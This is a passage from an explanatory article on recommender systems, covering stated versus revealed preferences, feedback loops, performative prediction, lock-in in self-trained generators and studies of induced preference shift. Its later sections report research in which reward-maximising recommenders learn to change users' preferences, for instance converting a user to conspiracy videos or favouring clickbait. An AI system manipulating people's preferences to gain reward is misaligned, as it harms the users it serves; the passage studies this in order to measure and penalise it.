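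Finally, stated preferences go out of date. The news app in Park's study stores only the latest version of each user's interests and doesn't record when they last changed. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that people might feel liberal on some days and "other days something else". Choices can go out of date too. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness.

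One advantage of an old statement over an old click is that a system can show it to the person and ask whether it still holds. A person can understand "In March, you asked for fewer disaster videos" more easily than a list of 400 viewing times.

### Combining requests with behaviour

Stated preferences and choices each have gaps that the other can fill, so several systems use both. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets people steer a recommender with plain-language requests, such as for content that would help them learn about other perspectives. It presents these requests as a counterweight to engagement history. The requests affect which candidates the recommender retrieves, as well as how it ranks them. If engagement history alone picked 500 candidates and none offered another perspective, reordering them could not satisfy the request.

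Compass, built by Barua and colleagues, is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. It does not control YouTube's recommender. A user writes a preference such as "scientific fun facts" and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". While the user scrolls, Compass occasionally prompts them to say whether a borderline video fits the preference, or suggests a new preference after they dislike something. It hides videos that match an "Avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. When that isn't enough, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

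The researchers tested this with 15 people over ten days. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to revise their preferences or adjust the feed again.

| Measure | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Revisions to preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
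| Rounds of simulated behaviour, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The result in the first row follows partly from Compass's design, because Compass kept adding videos of the kind counted there. The second row is better evidence that people wanted these videos. The requested videos took up a somewhat larger share of Compass users' time than of their feeds, so users were not just scrolling past them. But the groups were tiny, participants were recruited through personal connections and word of mouth, and the videos may have differed in length.

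The difference in revisions shows how much the effort of reporting matters. Both groups created similar numbers of preferences, but the seven people with the manual version made one revision in total, while Compass users made 92, 73 of them in the feed itself. One of the seven forgot the system existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". Compass did not significantly outperform the manual version at keeping out unwanted content, probably because both versions hid matching videos automatically.

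Barua and colleagues also show that a stated preference can be recorded as a choice. Compass sends likes to YouTube based on what a person says they prefer. One participant in Cen and colleagues' music study also expressed stated preferences as choices, but by hand. An analyst who later compared the choices in YouTube's records with the person's statements would find more agreement than the person's own behaviour warranted.

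Large platforms have begun to accept requests directly from users. According to Trattner, who studies news recommenders, Meta announced controls for Facebook on 13 October 2026 that let users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words, which language models interpret. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines the instructions with existing signals. Instagram and TikTok offer controls by topic, and TikTok says that its controls do not remove a subject entirely.

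### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Combining an instruction with existing signals can mean that the instruction gradually stops working. Suppose a platform starts out undecided about whether someone wants disaster videos. The person writes "no more disaster videos", and the platform treats this as 20 times as likely to come from someone who doesn't want them as from someone who does. The probability that the person wants them falls from 50% to 5%. Some disaster videos still get through, and the person watches a few to the end. If the platform treats each viewing as twice as likely from someone who wants such videos, the odds double each time:

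| Videos watched after the instruction | Probability that the person wants them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 62% |

After five videos the platform has overruled the instruction, and the person has no way of knowing why the disasters are back.

The error is in the platform's assumption that only people who want disaster videos tend to watch them, not in Bayes' rule. Someone might ask for fewer of these videos because they find it hard to stop watching them. If people who want the videos and people who want to be rid of them are equally likely to watch to the end, the probability that this person wants them should stay at 5% however many they watch. Once someone has asked for less of something, their watching it is much weaker evidence that they want it.

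An instruction is a request to act as well as evidence of a preference. When a customer tells a waiter to take the bread away, the waiter takes it, even if the customer has been eating it. Trattner argues similarly that when a user explicitly removes or pauses a topic in a feed, that choice should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end it early. A request to "show less" can remain adjustable, as long as the platform makes clear what the request means. Platforms should also let people reject one inferred interest without losing the rest, and explain what will fill the gap.

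The case for relying on people's choices is strongest where they struggle to say what they mean and have little reason to regret what they choose. In the lottery experiment, the agent given the prompt and the agent given the choices made different predictions for 25% of the questions. Each question had only two lotteries, so exactly one agent was right in each of these conflicts. The agent given the choices was three points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in about 56% of them. When Claude received both the prompt and the choices, it followed the prompt in 67% of conflicts, more often than accuracy alone would justify. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicts.

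Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference reflects how the two companies train their models, though the experiment does not test this. Two assistants with the same information about a person would sometimes act differently, and the person would probably not know there had been a conflict. For a decision that is hard to reverse, such as buying a ticket, an assistant could point out the conflict and ask. For a feed that changes every few seconds, constant questions would be tiresome, so how long an instruction lasts matters more.

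The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Trattner notes that neither rule creates a general right to reset a feed. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects.

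Trattner also wants auditors to check over time whether such controls work as promised. An auditor can easily spot an excluded topic that returns before the agreed date. It is harder to tell whether "show less" works, because a person who asks for fewer disaster videos in the week of an earthquake will probably see fewer a month later even if the platform ignores the request. The auditor would have to compare that person's feed with those of similar users who made no request.

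## Feedback loops when a system learns from choices among its own options

A platform that keeps showing someone disaster videos collects more records of that person watching them, then trains its next model on those records. This is a feedback loop, in which the options a system offers shape the choices it is next trained on. Even one round biases the record, because the system selects options to suit the person. The effect of many rounds depends on whether the person's preferences stay the same.

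Suppose the travel assistant has offered one traveller nothing but cottages for ten years. If the traveller still prefers houseboats, only the data have narrowed, and offering a few houseboats would begin to correct them. But the traveller may have grown so fond of cottages that they would now turn down a houseboat. That is a preference shift, a change in preference caused by the options a person was shown. The records could look the same in both cases.

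*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of models that influence what they predict, makes a similar distinction. In one kind of loop, earlier predictions determine which cases enter the training data, as when a bank has repayment records only for loans it approved. In another, which can occur at the same time, a decision changes the characteristics of the person it concerns.

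### Repeated training when tastes stay fixed

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the first kind of loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each of 100 rounds, and every user picked one item per round. Users knew about 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, but they favoured items near the top of the list. The tenth item had to look about six times as valuable as the first to have the same chance of being picked.

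The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that listed items at random and an ideal one that was given everyone's true utilities. In one version of the test, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds without personal recommendations, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, each one started after ten rounds and retrained every round on all the choices so far, including those its own lists had influenced.

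To measure how alike people's choices became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender. For each pair, they took all the items that either user had chosen and calculated the share that both had chosen, the same measure of overlap that Park used for news interests. People with similar tastes should have some overlap, so the researchers used the overlap under ideal recommendations as their benchmark.

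After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap rose above the benchmark for every recommender except the random one and kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users whose choices had become most like their neighbour's tended to do worst relative to the ideal. This may be because people with unusual tastes are harder for a recommender to represent.

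Since tastes were fixed, the excess similarity must have come from the lists. A user picks an item partly because it is near the top. The recommender treats the pick as evidence of taste, then moves similar items up the lists of that user and others like them. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to account for earlier recommendations increased utility and reduced the excess similarity, so retraining need not have this effect.

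### Whether individual purchases broaden or narrow

More recent simulations start from real records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, with product categories as the items. They simulated two years of shopping and retrained the recommender every month. They set an adoption rate, the probability that a customer picked from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently.

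They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A customer scores 0 if they have bought every item in their history equally often, and higher scores mean that a few items dominate. At the end of the simulation, the average customer's score was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender, so individual purchases were more evenly spread. But for most recommenders, sales across the whole shop became more concentrated, by as much as 28%.

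A feedback loop can make each customer's purchases more varied while making customers more alike. One recommender, LightGCN, ended up suggesting only the 20 most popular items. A customer who used to buy mostly coffee and cat food might then buy 20 different things, but everyone else would be buying the same 20. With full adoption of LightGCN, the average similarity between customers rose by 110%. Feedback loops do not always make people more alike, though. With another recommender, NeuMF, average similarity fell by 33%.

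A follow-up by most of the same researchers seems to find the opposite for individuals. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, ran eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. At every adoption rate, individual diversity declined over the two simulated years. The two results answer different questions, as these invented Gini scores show:

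| Adoption of recommendations | Start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Full | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the 2025 study, people who follow recommendations have more evenly spread purchases after two years than people who don't. The new finding in the 2026 study is that purchases within each group become less even over time.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gains in individual diversity are "illusory". That seems too strong, because in the table people's purchases are still more varied with recommendations than without them. The decline also happened at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed the recommender, so recommendations cannot be its only cause. In the simulation, people who choose independently pick from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% unfamiliar ones, so habit and popularity can reinforce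 themselves without a recommender.

The Gini score may also contribute, because it measures how evenly someone's purchases are spread over the items they buy, not how many different items they buy. Someone who has bought four items once each scores 0, and so does someone who has only ever bought coffee. If the first person buys one of the four items six more times, their score rises to 0.45. With one recommender on Last.fm, individual scores improved mainly because people spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

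Neither simulation can show whether people end up with things they like less. In one, when simulated customers choose independently, an item's utility depends on its popularity and random noise. The formula also includes the customer's average number of purchases, but this adds the same amount to every item's utility, so it doesn't affect a logit choice. Personal taste affects only which items the customer considers. Chaney and colleagues gave each user a separate utility for every item, but their users and items were invented.

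### Models that fit the data they produce

A system caught in such a loop can pass every test of accuracy that its owner runs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a way to describe this. Let θ (theta) be a model, D(θ) the data that arise when that model is in use, and Risk(θ, D) its average prediction error on data D. A model θ_S is performatively stable if, for every other model θ:

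Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

In other words, no other model fits the data from θ_S better than θ_S itself does, so retraining on those data gives no reason to change it. A model θ_O is performatively optimal if, for every other model θ:

Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here each model is evaluated on the data it would produce. A company can check stability with the records it has, but to check optimality it would need to know how people would behave under models it has never used. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

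The traveller in the earlier example would book 30% of cottages and 60% of houseboats. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts 30% for cottages but wrongly predicts 10% for houseboats, so it offers only cottages. The bookings match its predictions, so retraining changes nothing. The model is stable but badly wrong about what the traveller likes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them.

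Looking for the performatively optimal model might not help the traveller either. If the assistant knew both booking rates exactly, its mean squared error would be 0.21 when it offered cottages and 0.24 when it offered houseboats, because a 30% chance of a booking is easier to predict than a 60% chance. An assistant designed only to minimise prediction error would still offer cottages.

Predictions can also change how people behave towards the same option. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, can be adapted to a video app. Left alone, fans of cat videos finish 70% of them. The app promotes videos it expects people to finish, which raises the rate:

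actual rate = 0.70 + 0.25 × (predicted rate − 0.50)

A model that predicts 70% finds that fans finish 75%. Retrained to predict 75%, it finds 76.25%, and further retraining settles at 76.7%.

| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, but they describe fans already under its influence. The optimal model overestimates by ten percentage points and still has the lowest error, because its promotion makes fans more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting the present data better) from steering (changing the data to make prediction easier). Switching from the stable to the optimal model raises the error on the present data by 0.018, but the resulting change in behaviour lowers the error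 by 0.027.

Stable models matter in practice because retraining tends to lead to them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and people's behaviour responds only weakly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms also reaches stability, however people respond, as long as the algorithms do about as well in the long run as the best single model would have done on the same data.

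As with the pet shop's records, tests on past data may not expose the problem, and they favour models that resemble the one that produced the data. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering. Researchers often use its public data to compare recommenders, and other collaborative filtering methods will probably score well on those data whether or not they represent people's tastes better.

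### Generators trained on what people pick

A generator retrained on its own outputs can lose the ability to produce houseboats, whereas a recommender that stops showing them still has them in stock. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe how this loss could happen with Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects enlarged images, and later models may train on such data.

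Their analysis assumes that people choose by the logit model, that their utilities never change, and that the new model reproduces its training data exactly. If p(x) is the share of the model's outputs that are x, the next model's share is:

p_next(x) = p(x) × H(x)

H(x) is the average, over the other outputs that might appear on the slate, of:

k × exp(u(x)) / (sum of exp(u) over all k outputs on the slate)

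Here k is the slate size and u is utility. H(x) is above 1 if people pick x more often than chance, and below 1 if they pick it less often.

With two kinds of output, x and y, and slates of two, the calculation is simple. Suppose people choose x over y 73% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1. The model draws both outputs at random, so some pairs contain two x's or two y's and leave nothing to decide. The next share of x is therefore:

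p_next = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.73

If x starts at 60%, the results are:

| Round | Share of x | Pairs with one of each | Choices of x in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 48% | 73% |
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 73% |
| 2 | 81% | 31% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 21% | 73% |

By the eighth round, x makes up more than 99% of outputs, although people's preference for it has not changed. The raw share of x among the chosen outputs exaggerates that preference more each round. The last column stays accurate, but only an analyst who has kept the rejected outputs can calculate it. Fewer and fewer pairs also offer a choice between x and something else.

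Even a 51% preference would eventually bring x's share to nearly 100%, only more slowly, so one cannot tell from the final share how strong the preference was or whether everyone held it. The 27% of choices that went to y might be mistakes by people who all prefer x, or they might come from a minority who always want y. Because y nearly disappears in both cases, such a minority would lose the option it wants.

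Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that average reward, measured as the exponential of utility, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to how much it varies among the outputs. Eventually only the outputs with the highest utility remain, in their original proportions to one another. Larger slates speed this up. With an unlimited slate, x would go from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds. In that case, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of 1/t for departing from the original model. The penalty shrinks with each round, so the model moves further from where it started.

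Adding fixed data to every round limits the concentration. In the example, if half the training data is always 60% x and the other half consists of people's picks, the share of x settles at about 70%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained on such a mixture has a higher average reward than the original data and stays within a bounded distance of an optimal model.

### When preferences follow the outputs

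In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), people's preferences move as well. A list of numbers φ(x) (phi) describes each output's features, such as its subject or tone, and another list, w, describes what people currently like. The utility of x is the match between the two, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Each round has two updates:

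p_next(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) + s × p(x) × H(x)

w_next = (1 − d) × w + d × (average features of the new model's outputs)

In the first, s is the share of training data that comes from people's picks, and p_ref describes a fixed set of reference data, such as real photographs. H works as before, except that β, the rationality parameter, multiplies utility. The second moves preferences a fraction d of the way towards what the new model produces. (The paper also limits the length of w to 1, but this average never exceeds the limit.)

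This example again uses two kinds of output, x and y, with no features in common. People are indifferent between them at first, the model produces 60% x, and there are no reference data. β is 5, d is 0.5, and each slate has two outputs.

| Round | Share of x | Chance of choosing x over y afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 66% | 74% |
| 3 | 77% | 86% |
| 4 | 90% | 95% |
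| 5 | 98% | 98% |

In the first round, people pick at random, so the share of x doesn't change. But they have now seen more x than y, and the second update gives them a slight preference for x. Their picks then make x more common, which strengthens the preference. If y had started at 60% instead, they would have ended up preferring y just as strongly.

Someone who studied these people only in round 5 would correctly find that they strongly and consistently prefer x, which is also what the model mostly produces by then. But these people prefer x because it happened to be more common at the beginning. In the example, a smaller d delays this result but does not prevent it, because x is never in the minority and people can only drift towards it.

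### Lock-in and reference data

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any output can be an end point of this process, where the model produces only that output and people's preferences match it exactly. They also prove that an output with a large enough lead will take over completely, which they call "winner lock-in".

The proof requires a large lead. For outputs with no features in common, one must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and people's preferences must be close to it. With slates of two and a β of 5, the threshold is above 99.99%. The proof therefore covers the final stage of lock-in and does not establish how small an early lead can be and still cause lock-in. In the two-output example, a lead of any size is enough to cause it if people start out indifferent.

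Exact duplicates are an exception. If two outputs have the same features, people's choices cannot favour one over the other, so the model can end up producing any mixture of the two. This variety would be of little use to someone who wanted a third option.

With enough reference data, there is only one end point, and the model and its users reach it from any starting position. The proof requires:

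s × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

L_p and L_w limit how strongly the retrained model can respond to changes in the previous model and in people's preferences. They grow very quickly with β:

L_p = 2 exp(2β) × (2 + exp(2β))

L_w = 2β × exp(4β)

At β = 5, picks may make up no more than about one in ten billion training examples. At β = 1, the limit is still below 0.3%. No company could use these limits as practical targets, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they are worst cases.

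The two-output example shows how conservative the proof is. Suppose the reference data contain equal amounts of x and y, with β still at 5. If picks make up less than 4/9 of the training data, the share of x always returns to 50% and people become indifferent again. Above 4/9, an early lead persists. With picks at 80%, whichever output was more common at first ends up at about 89%. In this case, reference data therefore restore the 50% share only if they make up more than 5/9 of the training data, and the drift rate d doesn't affect that threshold.

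The reference data also determine where people's preferences end up. If x made up 70% of the data instead of 50%, people who had been indifferent would come to prefer x, whatever the model's starting point. A company that chooses reference data to prevent lock-in therefore also chooses which preferences its users will drift towards.

### Experiments with images and text

Wei and colleagues tested the equations by retraining real generators on choices made by simulated users. The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, and a classifier identified what they showed. The researchers used the logit formula to select 5,000 of these images according to the simulated preferences, then trained the generator on them, with or without real images.

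When the simulated users started out preferring aeroplanes and there were no real images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users preferred cats, cats became the dominant class instead. With 90% real images, evenly divided among the classes, the outputs stayed close to even in both cases. When half the images were real, the share of aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%.

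DDPM, a different type of image generator, changed more slowly. After ten rounds without real images, aeroplanes made up between 58.3% and 59.0% of its outputs in three runs. At the same settings, the equations predict about 94% after a single round. The equations assume that a new model perfectly reproduces its training data, but DDPM's images became blurrier with each round, which also lowered the classifier's confidence about what they showed.

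The text test used GPT-2, an early language model, and four categories of news. When users preferred sport and the training data included no real articles, sport made up more than 90% of outputs within ten rounds. Contrary to the theory, GPT-2's outputs were uneven and their proportions fluctuated from round to round even when it trained only on real articles, divided evenly among the categories.

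The researchers also looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks from disappearing, with each making up at least 8% of the images. They assigned these four classes a higher collection cost than the others.

| Reference data | Share from picks | Cost per round | Smallest protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
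| Designed | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed set consisted almost entirely of the four protected classes. It met the target at about two thirds the cost of the even set that also met it. The method worked less well for text, where the aim was to keep world news at 15% or more. The designed data cost more than either even set but reached only 14.0%.

### The assumptions behind lock-in

The experiments provide better evidence about picking and retraining than about changing preferences. In the main tests, the simulated users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the outputs in each round, so at least 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. The users also began with a strong preference for one class, while the classes were about equally common. The results therefore resemble Ferbach and colleagues' case of fixed preferences. The experiments don't test whether indifferent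 people come to prefer whatever was more common.

Lock-in slowed when Wei and colleagues raised the rate of drift to 30% per round. The users' preference for aeroplanes weakened at first, because most of the images they saw showed other things, then recovered as aeroplanes became more common. Preference shift can therefore delay the takeover of an option people already like, as well as start the takeover of one they don't yet prefer.

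The result also depends on how consistently people choose. When β was 1 instead of 5, the classes stayed close to balanced over 20 rounds. Real users may choose carefully between a cat and an aeroplane but almost at random between two similar cats, and a single value of β cannot represent both.

The model also has no outside option. Users must pick something from every slate, even if they dislike all of it, so the system could lock in on an output that nobody much wanted. And the model has only one set of preferences for the whole population. If half the users love x and the other half love y, the average user is indifferent, but lock-in would please one half and fail the other. Wei and colleagues sketch a version with separate groups and leave open whether the groups' preferences would converge.

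The most important assumption is that people come to like what they are shown. If they got tired of it instead, someone indifferent between x and y would begin to prefer y after seeing mostly x, and their picks would make y more common. In the equations, the outputs would move back towards balance, at least at first, even with no reference data. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of loop self-negating, because the response works against the prediction.

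## Options that change what a person wants

The lock-in equations assume that people come to like what a system shows them. This is difficult to test because a person's choices can change without any change in what they want.

### How to tell whether a preference has changed

Suppose a travel assistant spends a month showing mostly cottages to a traveller who used to book houseboats, and the traveller then books a cottage. The assistant may have swayed that one choice by putting the cottage at the top of the list with a "recommended" badge. Its descriptions may have convinced the traveller that houseboats are cold in spring, which is a change of belief. Or the traveller may now like cottages better even knowing all the facts, and only this change is a preference shift.

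Two further offers would help to tell these cases apart:

| Later offer of the same two rentals | Choice was swayed | Belief changed | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, no badge | Houseboat | Cottage | Cottage |
| The same, after correcting the false belief | Houseboat | Houseboat | Cottage |

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so the test needs a comparison group. Suppose that after a month, 40% of travellers who saw mostly cottages choose the houseboat in the neutral offer, compared with 55% of those who saw random rentals. When both groups learn that the houseboats have heating, the figures rise to 50% and 56%. The month of cottages accounts for the initial 15-point gap. Nine of those points came from a false belief about heating, and the other six may be a preference shift, although habit could also explain them. The comparison works only for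 groups, since nobody can observe the same traveller with and without the month of cottages.

The result may also depend on how long the researchers wait. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people whose opinions move towards the content they click on, but who also feel a constant pull back to an innate opinion. For a person with no social network, the opinion x changes like this:

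after a click: x_next = α × x_0 + β × x + (1 − α − β) × u

without a click: x_next = (α × x_0 + β × x) / (α + β)

Here x_0 is the innate opinion, u is the opinion expressed in the content, and α and β are weights. With x_0 = 0, u = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, someone who always clicks settles at an opinion of 0.29. Once they stop clicking, it falls to 0.11 and then to 0.04. In the lock-in equations, nothing moves a preference back when the outputs stop, so observing people during a break from the system would help show which model is more accurate.

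### Ratings, opinions and five days of advice

The clearest laboratory evidence concerns ratings. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it out of five. Before rating it, 177 of them saw a prediction of how much they would like it. The researchers had invented these predictions, setting each at either 1.5 or 4.5.

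The study, which also included experiments with other programmes and with jokes, found that seeing a prediction moved people's ratings towards it. A later paper by the same team, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that ratings shifted in proportion to how far off the prediction was. The size of the shift also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating a number they had seen.

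Participants gave their ratings immediately after watching, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted. A changed rating also doesn't have to mean a changed preference. Adomavicius and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people re-rated films they had already seen. When they saw no prediction, their new ratings closely matched their old ones. When the researchers displayed a prediction one point above or below the old rating, the new ratings moved in that direction. The prediction could not have changed how much they had enjoyed the films when they watched them.

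A linear pull can be written as:

rating = own opinion + k × (prediction − own opinion)

If k is 0.4, someone whose own opinion is 3 and who sees a prediction of 4 gives a rating of 3.4. The system's error appears to be 0.6 when it is really 1, and the system then trains on the distorted rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes adjusting such ratings afterwards. In this example, a company that knew k could recover the original opinion of 3. But if the prediction had made the person enjoy the programme more, the same adjustment would erase a real change.

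Writing assistants can affect their users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. The survey result is more important, because people may accept a suggested sentence just to save effort. But the survey measured opinions about social media, so the assistant may have changed people's beliefs about social media's effects rather than their preferences.

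In the longest of these experiments, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group the model had access to earlier conversations, in another it had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and in a third it had no personal information.

| Measure | Average change per day, all groups | Effect size per day (d) |
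|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Model's competence | +0.14 | 0.15 |
| Model's usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| Uptake of its advice | +0.08 | 0.08 |

Closeness rose by about 0.6 points between the first and last conversations, and the averages for the three groups differed by less than 0.1 points. Personalisation initially made people less willing to take the advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the questionnaire. Part of this gap must have come from the way the model talked, because the model with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The questionnaire group's gap narrowed to about 0.2 points by the fifth day.

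Repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, but they had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so some of the daily increase could reflect growing familiarity with the questions. They took the final measurements right after the fifth daily conversation, so it is unclear how long any of the effects lasted.

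By the end of the study, participants in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The questionnaire group did not show this decline. The study did not test how people rank the options a system offers, but this result concerns their outside option, which is to seek advice elsewhere. If talking to a friend becomes less appealing, people may accept a chatbot's advice more often, even though the advice is no better and they like it no more than before.

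### Why a system can gain by changing people

A system rewarded for each acceptance does better with people who are easy to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy: more content may exist for them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

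Suppose a traveller with broad tastes accepts half of the assistant's proposals. The assistant could instead propose party hotels five times in a row. The traveller accepts only 30% of these, but comes out of the experience as a party-hotel enthusiast who accepts 80% from then on. Over n proposals, the two policies bring in on average:

varied proposals: 0.5 × n

party hotels: 5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (n − 5)

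The second is larger from the ninth proposal onwards. Nobody has to intend this result. A training procedure that tries different policies and keeps the one with the most acceptances over a year will keep the policy of proposing party hotels once it has tried it, even without representing the traveller's preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as a change in the probabilities of the mental states people pass through, compared with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. These states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. A system has an incentive to influence people if every policy that maximises its objective would influence them.

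Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first such video is worth −100 to him, and each one after his conversion is worth 100. If showing nothing is worth 0, the running total is −100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead, and scores each video by what Bob thinks of it at the time, will therefore convert him. The researchers also prove more generally that a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about an irreversible change if the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could be without it.

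Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait pleases people immediately and then erodes their trust in the recommendations, so a system that optimises only for the next click favours it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Systems can also shift preferences without planning ahead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) presents a model in which recommenders can polarise tastes if they rely heavily on what has already worked.

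### Estimating a shift before it happens

Ideally, a company would find out how a recommender changes people before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose learning this from records of the options people were shown and the choices they made. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. A choice model, here a version of the logit, converts that estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the records. To test a new recommender, the company runs it on simulated users, adding each simulated choice to the history before the next round of recommendations.

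The company also needs to decide which shifts in preferences are acceptable. The researchers treat two paths as safe: the user's preferences stay as they were, or they change as they would with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The researchers then score each chosen item by the user's current preferences, by the initial ones, and by those the user would have had with random recommendations. Penalised training maximises the sum of the three scores.

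The researchers tested recommenders on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. The long-horizon recommenders used reinforcement learning to maximise their total score over ten choices, while the short-horizon ones considered only the next choice.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
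| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but it did so by shifting users' tastes so far that their choices had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalised version's high sum is unsurprising, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The more useful finding is that the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might be reluctant to accept.

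A real company cannot see true preferences and would have to rely on the neural network for both training and testing. Under those conditions, the penalised recommender had a true sum of 15.52, close to the network's estimate of 15.15. The unpenalised one had a true sum of 3.36, but the network estimated 7.17. The network ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the harm done by the worse one, possibly because the unpenalised recommender took users furthest from anything in the training records.

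The results provide little evidence about how often real recommenders shift preferences, because the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting them. They did this by making users with certain tastes choose more consistently. The method also requires a roughly correct model of how users choose. If a platform's users were watching on impulse, the network's estimates would show a growing habit as a changing preference.

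### Language models trained on approval

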